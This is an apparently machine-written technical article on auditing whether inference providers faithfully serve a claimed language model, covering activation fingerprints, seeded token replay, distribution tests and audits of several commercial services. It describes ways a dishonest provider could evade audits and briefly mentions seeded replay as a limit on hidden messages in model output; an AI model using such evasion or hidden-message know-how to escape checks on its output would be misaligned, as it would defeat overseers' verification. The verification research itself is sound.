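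TOPLOC shares this advantage, because its mantissa differences also vary by degree and a verifier can average them in the same way. Karvonen and colleagues averaged them in their comparison. For both schemes, they trained the same kind of simple classifier on half the tokens and tested it on the other half. The lower overhead in the table therefore comes from the fingerprint rather than a better threshold.

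The DiFR paper does not explain why projection needs only about half as many bytes as TOPLOC. One plausible reason is that TOPLOC stores the activations that rounding disturbs least, and those activations may also show less of the small errors from a compressed cache. The projection also includes the thousands of smaller activations, where such errors are more likely to show.

The comparison is a reasonably fair test of the two kinds of fingerprint, and it is more generous to TOPLOC than TOPLOC's own limits would be. It is less informative about the complete systems, because some of the lowest-overhead TOPLOC settings kept only the largest activation of each chosen token, and because the overhead comparison covers just one deviation, on which the classifiers had been trained. In practice, a verifier has to choose a threshold before it knows what the provider has changed. AUC does not test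 that choice because it summarises performance over many thresholds.

### What a forger would have to compute

The economic argument against forging TOPLOC's fingerprints also applies to Activation-DiFR, because a provider that serves text from a degraded model must also run the correct model to produce valid fingerprints. On a busy service, running the correct model in prefill costs 20 to 33% as much as honest decoding.

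In the simplest case, where all decoding time is spent fetching weights, 4-bit weights cut that time by two-thirds to three-quarters. With the extra pass included, the provider would still save between a third and a little over half. Reading the KV cache and keeping both versions of the model in memory would reduce this saving, perhaps heavily, but not necessarily to zero.

The argument fails if the provider can make fingerprints on request instead of committing to them before the verifier draws its sample. The provider could then run the correct pass only on the sampled replies. If the verifier samples one reply in a hundred, this would add at most about 0.3% to the provider's costs.

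The fingerprinted tokens must also be spread through the reply. If they all came from the first 32 tokens, the provider could run the correct model that far and then switch to a cheaper one. If some come from near the end, a cheating provider has to run the correct model on almost the whole text, because each hidden state depends on all the tokens before it.

A dishonest provider might also try to estimate the *k* numbers without running the correct model. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss guarantee applies to vectors chosen independently of the projection, but here the provider knows *P*. It could train a small network to predict, from the 4-bit model's hidden state, how much the correct model's hidden state would differ along those *k* directions. Using a new seed for every reply would make this harder, since the network would have to predict the difference in every direction.

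Karvonen and colleagues did not test such forgeries. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* provides the closest evidence. It simulated attackers who had the full weights and generous computing time. On that paper's measure of separation, the attackers' reconstructed activations averaged 0.410 from the true ones and never came closer than 0.373. But that scheme checks a path through all the model's layers, whereas someone forging an Activation-DiFR fingerprint has to match only a few numbers per token, to within the tolerance for benign noise, and can start from a close copy of the right model.

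Even a genuine fingerprint does not show how the provider chose its tokens. For applications that need the highest confidence, Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining Activation-DiFR with Token-DiFR, which checks that choice.

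## Token-DiFR: replaying the random choice of each token

Token-DiFR, which Karvonen and colleagues proposed alongside Activation-DiFR, checks how the provider chose each token. The provider stores only the seed. The verifier uses that seed, the prompt, the reply and the sampling settings to repeat the random draw at every position and work out which token an honest provider would have picked.

### Separating the randomness from the model

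The method relies on a way of sampling that keeps the random numbers apart from the model's scores. Huijben, Kool and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions*, survey its uses in machine learning. In Gumbel-Max sampling, the program draws a separate random number for every token in the vocabulary, adds it to the token's logit, and emits the token with the highest total. For token *v* the total, or noisy logit, is

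*z*ᵥ = ℓᵥ + *T* *g*ᵥ, with *g*ᵥ = −ln(−ln *u*ᵥ),

where ℓᵥ is the logit, *T* is the temperature and *u*ᵥ is a random number between 0 and 1. The values *g*ᵥ follow what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution, with a spread of about 1.28. At temperature zero the noise vanishes and the rule becomes greedy decoding.

This rule picks each token with exactly its proper probability *p*ᵥ. Liu and Han (2026) explain why in *Break Step* for an equivalent rule in vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models. vLLM draws a number *q*ᵥ for each token from an exponential distribution, the usual model for the waiting time until a random event, and emits the token with the largest *p*ᵥ/*q*ᵥ. The inverse, *q*ᵥ/*p*ᵥ, is the waiting time for an alarm that rings at an average rate of *p*ᵥ, so vLLM emits the token whose alarm rings first. The chance that this is token *v* is its share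 of the combined rate, which is *p*ᵥ because the rates add up to 1. The logarithm of *p*ᵥ/*q*ᵥ is ln *p*ᵥ − ln *q*ᵥ, and −ln *q*ᵥ is the Gumbel noise *g*ᵥ, so both rules pick the same token.

A verifier replays the provider's random draws with the model's input unchanged. The seed supplies the noise the provider used, and one prefill pass supplies the logits, apart from rounding differences. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), a project on generating student essays, also records and replays the noise behind a text, but it changes the input to see how the text would have differed.

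Once the noise is fixed, two honest runs can pick different tokens only when the two highest totals are closer together than the rounding differences between the runs. This is rare. Even when the model gives two tokens equal probability, their totals come within 0.02 of each other only 1% of the time.

Karvonen and colleagues report that over 98% of tokens match exactly between provider and verifier. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, the rate was 99% in every honest set-up, even when the provider and verifier used different chips or software. It was lower for Qwen3-30B-A3B on some mismatched equipment. *MarginGate* (2026) independently measured the same kind of noise and found that changing only the batch size altered 0.3% to 1.3% of tokens across five models, counting only positions before the two texts diverged.

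Part of a 99% match comes from tokens that the model would produce with any seed, because a language model is almost certain about many of its tokens. When Karvonen and colleagues used the wrong seed, 76% of Llama's tokens and 85% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's still matched. In a sharper test, Liu and Han rebuilt vLLM's random draws for two small models and replayed old texts, restarting the replay once wherever a text had diverged. The right seed reproduced 98% of all tokens, and at least 97% of those that were not the model's most likely choice. Draws from a different seed reproduced only 4% of these less likely tokens.

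### Scoring a token

For each position, the verifier computes its own noisy logits *ẑ*ᵥ and compares the highest with that of the token *t* that the provider claims to have drawn:

score = min( maxᵥ *ẑ*ᵥ − *ẑ*ₜ , cap ).

The score is zero if the verifier would have picked the claimed token. Otherwise it measures how far that token was from being picked, up to a fixed cap.

Suppose the temperature is 1 and three tokens have logits of 2.0, 1.8 and 0.5. The seed gives them noise of 0.1, 0.4 and −0.2, so the totals are 2.1, 2.2 and 0.3, and the sampler picks the second token. If the provider claims the second token, the score is 0. If it claims the first, the score is 2.2 − 2.1 = 0.1, and if it claims the third, the score is 2.2 − 0.3 = 1.9.

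An honest provider could easily produce a score of 0.1. If the provider's first logit had been 2.06 instead of 2.0 and its second 1.74 instead of 1.8, the first token would have won by 0.02. More generally, if every provider logit is within ε of the verifier's, an honest token can't score above 2ε, because rounding can raise one total by at most ε and lower the other by at most ε. A score of 1.9 would therefore require an error of at least 0.95 in one of the two logits, which is far too large for ordinary rounding.

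This limit holds only if the provider and verifier choose from the same candidate tokens. With top-k or top-p sampling, tokens that fail the filter can't be chosen, however large their noise. A tiny rounding difference can put a token inside the filter on one machine and outside it on the other. If the provider emits a token that the verifier's filter excludes, the gap is infinite and the score is set to the cap. If the verifier's filter admits a token that the provider's excluded, and that token's noise is large, the gap can be large even though the logits hardly differ.

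Filters probably explain most of the large scores among honest tokens. On Llama 3.1 8B, with the provider and verifier both using an H200 chip, 99.9% of honest tokens scored 0.12 or less. But one in 10,000 scored above 1.93, one in 100,000 above 4.28, and about four in 10,000 failed the verifier's filter. A single token therefore can't prove that a provider is dishonest, because even an honest reply of ordinary length will sometimes contain one that fails the filter.

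### From token scores to a verdict

The verifier therefore averages the scores of many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs. Karvonen and colleagues collected scores from honest runs on several set-ups, drew random batches of between 1 and 10,000 tokens, and fitted a simple classifier to the batch averages, as they did for Activation-DiFR. They treated a batch as suspicious only if its average score was higher than those of honest batches, to avoid penalising a provider whose equipment matched the verifier's unusually well.

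The best cap depends on the kind of error, and in some experiments a well-chosen cap reduced the number of tokens needed by more than a factor of five. Quantization changes many tokens slightly. A cap at the 99.9th percentile of honest scores, roughly 0.12 for Llama, works well here because it keeps a rare honest outlier from swamping these small mismatches. A rare software bug leaves most tokens untouched but makes a few badly wrong. A cap of 0.12 would throw away most of that evidence, so the 99.999th percentile works better.

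No single cap suits every fault, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend computing several averages from the same scores and monitoring them all. They also tried converting each gap into a likelihood under Gaussian noise, which helped only modestly. Counting mismatches did worse than averaging the gaps, because a count gives a gap of 0.1 the same weight as a gap of 1.9.

Collecting honest runs from every type of chip and every serving program would be tedious for an ordinary auditor. Karvonen and colleagues suggest instead running the verifier's own system with a small deliberate change, such as an 8-bit KV cache, and flagging any provider that deviates more than this altered system does. But a provider can then compress its own cache to 8 bits without being flagged.

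The reference run must also use the number format that the provider advertises. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* tested Token-DiFR on models whose weights an attacker had prepared to behave normally at full precision but maliciously once quantized to 4 bits. Because Token-DiFR measures distance from the specification, using a full-precision reference caused it to flag harmless 4-bit models as well as malicious ones. With a 4-bit baseline, it flagged every malicious version of the three models tested and none of the clean ones.

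### The main experiment

Karvonen and colleagues tested Token-DiFR on the same three models and prompts as Activation-DiFR, in nine configurations per model. The reference configuration ran vLLM on an H200 with 16-bit weights, a temperature of 1.0, top-p of 0.95, top-k of 50 and a fixed seed. Four others were honest but noisier: H200s in groups of four, a single A100, A100s in groups of four, and an H200 running Hugging Face software instead of vLLM. The remaining four each changed one setting, using 4-bit weights, an fp8 KV cache, a temperature of 1.1 or the wrong seed.

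The DiFR paper puts the output at about a million tokens per configuration, although its tables of scores cover between 380,000 and 810,000.

The share of tokens on which provider and verifier disagree shows how hard each deviation is to detect. The honest range in this table covers only the set-ups that used vLLM.

| Tokens that differ from the verifier's choice | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
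|---|---|---|---|
| Honest provider | 1% | 1% | 0–3% |
| fp8 KV cache | 3% | 3% | 4% |
| 4-bit weights | 8% | 8% | 7% |
| Wrong seed | 24% | 21% | 15% |

Token-DiFR needs much more text than Activation-DiFR because tokens that match the correct model's output contain no evidence of the change, and more than nine in ten match even with 4-bit weights. Activation-DiFR gets some information from every token, because the activations differ slightly even when the chosen token is the same.

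The results below are again for Qwen3-30B-A3B, with honest runs from the different vLLM set-ups mixed together.

| Tokens | Wrong seed, AUC | Wrong seed, AUC at 1% FPR | 4-bit weights, AUC | 4-bit weights, AUC at 1% FPR | fp8 KV cache, AUC | fp8 KV cache, AUC at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.871 | 0.674 | 0.707 | 0.547 | 0.593 | 0.511 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.978 | 0.792 | 0.832 | 0.537 |
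| 300 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.922 | 0.587 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.718 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.930 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The abstract's claim that Token-DiFR detects 4-bit quantization "with AUC > 0.999 within 300 output tokens" is based on the full AUC, which gives equal weight to thresholds with many false alarms. At 1% FPR, the AUC is 0.977 for 300 tokens and 1.0 for 1,000. By the conversion used for Activation-DiFR, 0.977 means the test catches about 95% of deviating batches. That is still a strong result for a test that uses a single medium-length reply and needs no fingerprint or change to the provider's software.

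The 8-bit cache is much harder to detect. With 300 tokens, the full AUC is 0.922, but at a 1% false positive rate the test catches only about 17% of batches. It catches 44% with 1,000 tokens and 86% with 3,000. Activation-DiFR reached 86% with eight tokens.

On Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, Karvonen and colleagues found that 100 to 500 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights or a wrong seed, and 1,000 to 5,000 were enough for subtler changes such as the 8-bit cache. Mixing different chips and software into the honest baseline made almost no difference for these two models, but on Qwen3-30B-A3B it hid the smallest deviations, including the change of temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

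A batch of 5,000 tokens usually contains ten or more replies, so for subtle deviations Token-DiFR tests the batch rather than each reply. If a provider degrades only a tenth of its traffic, the normal replies in the batch make the degradation harder to detect, as in any pooled test. This hardly matters to an auditor who expects the whole service to be either right or wrong, and several thousand tokens cost a few cents.

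### What cross-entropy leaves out

If the provider won't disclose its seed, the verifier can fall back on cross-entropy, the average of −ln *p*ₜ over the claimed tokens.

In the example with three tokens, the model's probabilities are 49%, 40% and 11%, which give cross-entropies of 0.71, 0.91 and 2.21. With the seed used, only the second token is correct, but the first gets a better cross-entropy score. Even the third wouldn't look suspicious, because a correctly run model picks such a token about one time in nine. A verifier that doesn't account for the noise therefore can't tell an unlikely token from an incorrect one.

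Honest text therefore has very uneven cross-entropy. For Llama 3.1 8B, it averages about 0.51 with a spread of 0.93, and cutting the weights to 4 bits raises the average to only 0.56. The verifier has to detect this shift of 0.05 in a measure whose spread is nearly twenty times as large. Honest Token-DiFR scores average close to zero with a spread of 0.04, because the seed accounts for almost all the randomness. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that detecting deviations such as quantization takes 5 to 10 times as many samples with cross-entropy as with Token-DiFR.

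Karvonen and colleagues defeated the cross-entropy check by lowering the temperature slightly, from 1.0 to 0.89 for the 4-bit model and to 0.96 for the model with the 8-bit cache. Quantization makes the text a little more surprising, and the lower temperature cancels this out.

The experiment probably makes cross-entropy look a little worse than it is. On Llama, the adjustment overshot, leaving the disguised 4-bit model with an average of 0.46, below the honest average. The classifier ignored scores below the honest average, but a test that also treated low scores as suspicious might have caught this attempt with enough tokens. However, a provider that tuned its temperature more carefully could match the honest average exactly. The same trick doesn't work against Token-DiFR. It raised the 4-bit model's average score on Llama from 0.04 to 0.05, because the altered temperature departed further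 from the specification.

Cross-entropy has one advantage over Token-DiFR, which is that it better detects a small change in temperature. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 increases Llama's average cross-entropy from 0.51 to 0.62, a larger shift than 4-bit weights produce. The Token-DiFR score barely changes, because increasing the same noise by a tenth seldom alters which token is chosen. Both scores come from the same prefill pass, so a verifier with the seed may as well compute both.

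### Comparing distributions of replies

Other tests ask whether a provider's replies, taken together, look like those of the claimed model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts to the provider and to a reference model, several times each. They count the positions at which two replies have the same token, and average this count over pairs of replies. Their measure of distance is

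(average among the provider's replies) + (average among the reference replies) − 2 × (average between the two groups).

If two replies from the same group agree at 12 positions on average, and two replies from different groups agree at 11, the distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 11 = 2. To check whether 2 is unusually large, the tester repeats the calculation many times with both groups drawn from the reference model.

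With 25 prompts, ten replies to each and a false alarm rate of 5%, the median chance of detecting quantized or watermarked models was 77.4%. Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial services offering Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than $1 per audit, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Some of those 11 were further from the reference than an entirely different model would be.

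A later paper, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that the test detected quantization in smaller models less than 20% of the time, and often only about 5% of the time, which is no better than the false alarm rate. It also measured large distances between two copies of the same model when a reputable provider served one of them, so a legitimate difference in serving software can look like model substitution.

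The audit in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* needs only one reply per prompt from the provider, which makes it harder to recognise. The auditor generates 100 replies to the same prompt with the reference model, then scores these and the provider's reply by how highly the reference model ranks their tokens. If the provider runs the same model, its reply is equally likely to fall anywhere among the 100, so its positions over many prompts should be spread evenly. A standard statistical test measures any unevenness.

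The rank test worked for 4-bit versions of three models, though far from perfectly. For 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, it raised an alarm about 5% of the time on average, the rate expected with no deviation. Each trial used 100 replies of up to 30 tokens, or at most 3,000 tokens from the provider. Token-DiFR could detect an 8-bit cache from about that much text, although the models and the kind of 8-bit change were different. The rank test takes the verifier far more work, because it generates up to 300,000 reference tokens one at a time, while Token-DiFR passes the provider's 3,000 tokens through prefill once.

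Two tests from 2026 confirm that methods without a seed work well when the provider replaces the whole model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) substituted each of 16 models for every other. With 250 requests per audit, the average evidence clearly separated all 240 substitutions from honest service. The auditor needs only a stored sample of genuine replies, so the test could include several versions of Claude, whose weights are not public and would be required for Token-DiFR. For finer changes, *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that its test could not distinguish neighbouring temperatures, and that whether it could detect 4-bit weights depended on the model and the prompts.

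These tests also leave a dishonest provider more freedom, because any text typical of the model will pass. For example, a provider could run the model properly five times and deliver the reply that best suits its interests. With a fixed seed, there is one correct token at nearly every position. Researchers have studied the same check as a way to limit hidden messages in a model's output, since a sender who can't choose between tokens can encode very little.

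### Who chooses the seed

That guarantee disappears if the provider can pick the seed after reading the prompt. It could try a thousand seeds, keep the reply it likes best and report the seed that produced it, and the replay would still match. The customer should supply the seed, or both sides should agree on a rule that computes it from something the provider can't control.

Every request also needs its own seed. If a provider used one seed for all requests to simplify its records, vLLM would give them all the same random draws. Liu and Han found that with a shared seed, between 6% and 9% of texts from five models opened with the same three words as another text, even though the prompts were different. With separate seeds, at most 0.3% did. Checking replies one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each reply is a valid sample on its own.

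The verifier must also know exactly how the provider turns a seed into noise. vLLM's code for this is public and only a few dozen lines long. Karvonen and colleagues urge providers of open-weight models to adopt one standard sampling routine, since otherwise an auditor has to write a separate check for each company. If the provider logs its seeds, the verifier can check any past request, even one that nobody planned to audit when it was served. At temperature zero there is no noise to reproduce, so the verifier doesn't need the provider's help.

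### Finding one's own bugs

A company that checks its own servers already has the weights, the seeds and the sampling code. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* shows why such a company might want to use them. In August and early September 2025, three separate faults lowered the quality of Claude's replies. Two of them had different causes, although Karvonen's team describes them as a single bug.

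One fault, on servers with Google's TPU chips, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in the context, so Thai and Chinese characters appeared in English replies. Another affected top-k, the step that selects the most likely tokens before the draw. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate version that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely candidates. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results and could drop the most likely token. A workaround from December 2024 hid this bug until late August, when Anthropic removed the workaround because its engineers believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The third fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first and 16% in the worst hour.

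Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial deployments to small groups of servers, but none caught these faults in time. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a benchmark that marks only the final answer may not detect it. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, so they had trouble finding examples of the faults.

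Replaying sampled traffic avoids several of these difficulties. It evaluates every token, including those in replies that turned out well. Suppose a bug makes the server emit a token whose probability is 5% instead of one whose probability is 90%. If the two had equal noise at temperature 1, the score would be ln(0.90/0.05), or about 2.9, which fewer than one in 10,000 honest Llama tokens reached. A stray Thai character would normally fail the verifier's filter and get the maximum score. An automated check could also report the scores without showing anyone the conversation, although the company would have to keep the prompt and reply long enough to replay them.

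Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug of this general kind, in which the sampler ignored the logits on 1% of tokens and picked at random from the top 2 or the top 32 candidates. On Llama 3.1 8B, Token-DiFR detected both versions from modest batches. Detecting a bug that affects one token in a thousand, or only certain batch sizes, would require more text and a sample that covers the conditions in which the bug occurs.

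Replay can detect a fault only if the reference run doesn't share it. Anthropic's top-k code gave wrong results on TPUs but not on ordinary processors, so a verifier using the same chips and compiler might have repeated the error and given the reply a perfect score. An independent implementation would avoid that, but it adds benign noise. Anthropic serves Claude on three families of chips and already has to keep them equivalent, so it has independent implementations to compare, though the scores of honest runs would vary widely across them. In its postmortem, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous checks on production systems and did not mention seeded replay.

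## An audit of five public Llama services

A customer usually can't see a service's seeds, sampling code or logs, but can still recompute its tokens by requesting greedy decoding (temperature zero), which involves no random draw. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used this method to audit five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B to the public: Groq, SiliconFlow, Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra.

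### Why greedy replies need no seed

Without random noise, the Token-DiFR score is the gap between the highest logit and the logit of the token the service returned. If three tokens have logits of 2.0, 1.8 and 0.5, a service gets a score of 0 for returning the first and 0.2 for returning the second, whatever its seed. The auditor doesn't need to know the top-k or top-p settings either, since the token with the highest logit passes both filters.

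The auditor sends an ordinary request with the temperature set to zero, saves the reply and runs it through their own copy of the model. The service doesn't have to disclose or change anything. Karvonen and colleagues write in their ICML abstract that anyone can already audit services for open-weight models this way.

Karvonen's team first ran four vLLM set-ups of their own to get reference scores. One was the standard 16-bit model, and the other three used fp8 weights, an fp8 KV cache and 4-bit weights, respectively. Each set-up generated replies to 2,000 prompts with greedy decoding, up to 500 tokens per reply. The team then replayed all the replies through the 16-bit model and averaged the scores for each set-up.

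They then sent the same prompts to the five services and scored the replies in the same way. Each service returned about 500,000 tokens, or 250 per reply. Karvonen and colleagues give a few dollars per million tokens as a typical price, so this costs a dollar or two per service. In the main experiment, Token-DiFR needed only a few thousand tokens of Llama output to detect an 8-bit cache. With so much more text here, chance has little effect on the scores, but they are hard to explain.

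### Where the services fell

| Service | Score against the 16-bit reference | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Groq | Between the 16-bit model and the fp8 KV cache | Fits its advertised format, close to 16-bit |
| SiliconFlow | Near the fp8 weights | Fits its advertised fp8 format |
| Cerebras | Higher than both | Older chat template and system prompt, at least in part |
| DeepInfra | Higher than both | Older chat template and system prompt, at least in part |
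| Hyperbolic | Higher than both | None offered |

Groq designs its own chips, yet its replies differed less from the reference than replies from a GPU with an 8-bit cache. Unusual hardware therefore doesn't necessarily produce enough benign noise to spoil the test, at least for a small model without mixture-of-experts layers.

SiliconFlow's score is consistent with what the company advertised, but doesn't prove that it used 8-bit weights. In the main experiment, 8-bit weights and an 8-bit KV cache each changed about 3% of Llama's tokens. An average score measures the size of a deviation but gives little evidence of its cause.

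For Cerebras and DeepInfra, the likely cause is the chat template, the fixed text that a service wraps around a customer's message before passing it to the model. The template marks who is speaking and often includes a system prompt with general instructions. Karvonen and colleagues inspected the two services by hand and found that both used an earlier Llama template with an older system prompt. The auditor's model therefore processed each reply after a slightly different prompt than the service had used, which changes the logits throughout the reply even if the weights are identical.

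DiFR suggests that the templates account for much of the difference, but it doesn't separate their effect from others. An auditor could do so by replaying the saved replies with the older template, which would take one more prefill pass and no new requests to the services. If the scores fell to the level of the 16-bit model, the template would explain the whole difference. If they fell only to the 4-bit level, the template would have been hiding a second deviation.

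A high score therefore shows that the service uses a different specification from the auditor's, but not that the service is worse. The cause could be heavy quantization that lowers the quality of answers, or just a harmless old system prompt. Low scores are easier to interpret, because a service that matches the reference on half a million tokens can't have made a large change to the weights, number format or prompt for those requests.

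### How Moonshot checks Kimi K2 vendors

Moonshot AI checks the vendors of its Kimi K2 model by comparing behaviour instead of recomputing tokens. The company began doing this after users complained that Kimi K2 worked much better on some services than on others, especially when calling tools (making structured requests to run outside programs, such as a search). Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each vendor and compares the responses with those of Moonshot AI's official service.

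One measure is whether the vendor's model calls a tool on the same requests as the official one:

similarity = 2 × (requests on which both call a tool) / (vendor's tool calls + official tool calls).

The other measure is the share of the vendor's tool calls that follow the required format. The table shows selected results from 15 November 2025, the same month as the Llama audit, for two versions of the model. "Pass" means the similarity reached Moonshot's threshold, which was 80% for K2-0905 and 73% for K2 Thinking.

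| Vendor | K2-0905, similarity | K2-0905, valid calls | K2 Thinking, similarity | K2 Thinking, valid calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInfra | Pass | 100% | Pass | 86.9% |
| SiliconFlow | Pass | 99.8% | Pass | 99.0% |
| Together | Pass | 72.0% | Pass | 84.6% |
| NovitaAI | Pass | 100% | 72.2% | 96.5% |
| Chutes | Pass | 96.7% | 68.1% | 83.1% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 100% | not listed | not listed |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 84.5% | not listed | not listed |

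Groq came closest to the reference in the Llama audit but failed the similarity test on K2-0905, while DeepInfra did the reverse. These results don't conflict, because the two checks measure different things on different models. But they show that a customer can't assume a company that serves one model faithfully does the same with another.

The similarity measure is much coarser than Token-DiFR. Without a shared seed, even repeated runs of the official service averaged only 84% similarity on K2-0905 and 76% on K2 Thinking. The official K2 Thinking run called a tool on 1,958 of the 4,000 requests, so a broken vendor that called a tool every time would still score 66% against it, only seven points below the threshold. Chutes nearly did this, with 3,657 tool calls. Small changes such as an 8-bit cache could easily pass.

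The check does work at ordinary temperatures, though, and it directly measures something users depend on. It also needs no verifier hardware, which matters for a model as large as Kimi K2. Llama 3.1 8B runs on a single GPU, but serving Kimi K2 in 8 bits with long contexts takes at least 16, according to Moonshot guidance cited in *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026).

Differences in the prompt caused trouble here too. Kimi K2 needs the labels on earlier tool calls to follow a particular format, and Moonshot AI says its official service silently renames them before the model reads the conversation. A vendor that runs the correct weights but leaves the labels alone gives the model a different prompt. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recommends using copies of Kimi K2 with chat templates updated after a certain revision. Running an open model correctly evidently depends on details that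 its developer handles in its own software, and vendors may not know about them.

In 2026 Moonshot AI released a broader set of tests alongside Kimi K2.6. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes six tests, including image reading, programming and mathematics. The mathematics test requires very long answers and is meant to expose cache bugs and quantization damage that short tests miss. Running all six one after another took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. The company also promised a public leaderboard.

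Moonshot found that wrong sampling settings caused many of the poor benchmark scores users had reported. Its official service now requires a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model reasons before answering, and one of the new tests checks whether vendors enforce the required settings. Enforcement prevents this mistake, but it also seems to rule out greedy audits, because a vendor that enforces a temperature of 1.0 can't honour a request for zero. An auditor would therefore need the seed.

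### Audits in 2026

OpenRouter now publishes benchmark scores for each provider of a model. *So you want to use OpenRouter?* (Moustafa, 2026) reproduces the 7 September scores for the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731. DeepSeek's own service scored 90% on difficult science questions and 81% on a tool-calling test. Most other providers scored 5 to 7 points lower on tool calling. DigitalOcean scored 75% on the science questions and 58% on tool calling.

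In an audit from August, Wu and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent measured how far six outside services for a DeepSeek model differed from DeepSeek's own. They sent each of 12 prompts 50 times and counted the one-token answers. If a service gives answer *i* a share *q*ᵢ of the time and DeepSeek's service gives it probability *p*ᵢ, the difference is

Σᵢ *q*ᵢ ln(*q*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ),

which is zero when the two agree. Wu and colleagues averaged this over the prompts and corrected for the small samples. DeepSeek's service scored −0.0007 against its own probabilities, while the outside services scored between 0.12 and 0.57. For scale, a service that split its answers 80 to 20 where DeepSeek's would split them evenly would score 0.19. All six differed by far more than chance would explain, but the test can't show whether the weights, number format or something else was responsible.

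A large difference again did not mean poor quality. Alibaba's cloud service had the largest difference, at 0.57, yet its international service was among the best on OpenRouter's tests a few weeks later. DigitalOcean had one of the smallest, at 0.125, and was among the worst on those tests. The deployments in the audit and in OpenRouter's tests may not have been identical, but Wu and colleagues also found little relation between their measure and accuracy on science questions.

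Wu and colleagues found a possible clue to DigitalOcean's results in longer replies. Over 20 runs of 500 tokens, its deviations from DeepSeek's service varied more than those of any other service, and it had the run with the largest deviation. This would fit a service where some servers run a poorer configuration, although they didn't establish the cause. An average over short prompts could easily miss such a fault.

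*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 services for gpt-oss-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, using a fixed set of prompts at temperature zero. Its results are hard to rely on because it gives the largest gap on one mathematics test as 12.5 points in some places and 9.5 in others.

Karvonen and colleagues warn that the five Llama services may have changed since November 2025. Providers can update their software or weights at any time, so a customer choosing a service should repeat the audit on the exact model version it plans to use and keep repeating it afterwards.

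### Services that recognise an audit

A service can easily evade a temperature-zero audit by running the correct model only for temperature-zero requests. The audit is therefore good at finding honest mistakes, such as an outdated template, but weak against a service that expects to be tested.

A greedy request leaves the service no temperature to adjust, so the trick that defeated cross-entropy in the main experiment is unavailable. Karvonen and colleagues found that cross-entropy and Token-DiFR gave similar results in this audit. A service could still generate several candidate replies and return the one with the lowest cross-entropy, but this would take extra computation. Token-DiFR would penalise such a reply wherever it departed from the highest-scoring token.

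An auditor can also send requests that look ordinary. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) distinguishes services that substitute a model without inspecting traffic, services that recognise known audit prompts, and services that try to imitate the right model's answers. Bruckner writes new paraphrases of everyday questions for each audit, so a service can't recognise them from a list. Moonshot has published only half of its tool-calling prompts, which offers some protection for the same reason. But Wu and colleagues point out that a service may still recognise the style of a new prompt, and that no such audit works against a service that identifies test traffic perfectly.

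Combining the methods would make evasion harder. An auditor could use greedy replay to find small errors. They could then compare distributions of answers at ordinary temperatures to check that the same model serves both kinds of request. A large difference between the two results would be suspicious. The combined audit would catch a substituted model more reliably than a slightly quantized one, because tests without a seed are less sensitive.

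### Closed models

Token-DiFR requires the model's weights, so customers can't use it on a closed model such as Claude or GPT unless the developer lets a trusted auditor run the model.

A customer who buys a closed model through a reseller can use Bruckner's method, which compares the reseller's answers with those from the developer's own service and needs neither weights nor logits. This can reveal that the reseller has substituted a cheaper model. But if the developer serves a degraded model everywhere, the answers will match and the method will miss the degradation.

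Some providers now offer evidence from the hardware instead. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes services that run on protected machines whose chips sign a certificate of the code being run. The customer can check the certificate before sending a prompt, and outside auditors can later compare it with published fingerprints of the source code. Providers that offer this carry at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, but OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference, which builds on the same kind of hardware. A certificate can show that a service runs the software it claims to run, even when the weights are secret, but that software could still include an outdated chat template or a faulty sampler.

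## Speculative decoding and other changes in how tokens are chosen

Token-DiFR's replay depends on the provider's exact sampling procedure, which providers sometimes change, usually to save time. The new procedure may be just as faithful to the model, but a verifier that replays the old one will find mismatches throughout the text.

In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks those predictions together. Karvonen and colleagues write that this often makes generation 2 to 3 times faster.

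### Draft, accept, resample

One round of the standard method has five steps:

1. The draft model generates a few tokens, say four, one after another.
2. The large model processes all four in a single pass. This gives its own probabilities at those positions and at the one that follows.
3. The server goes through the drafted tokens from left to right. If the draft model gave token *t* the probability *p*ₜ and the large model gives it *q*ₜ, the server accepts it with probability min(1, *q*ₜ/*p*ₜ).
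4. At the first rejection, the server discards that token and all the drafts after it. It draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to max(0, *q*ᵥ − *p*ᵥ).
5. If the server accepts all four, it draws a fifth "bonus" token from the large model's probabilities for the next position.

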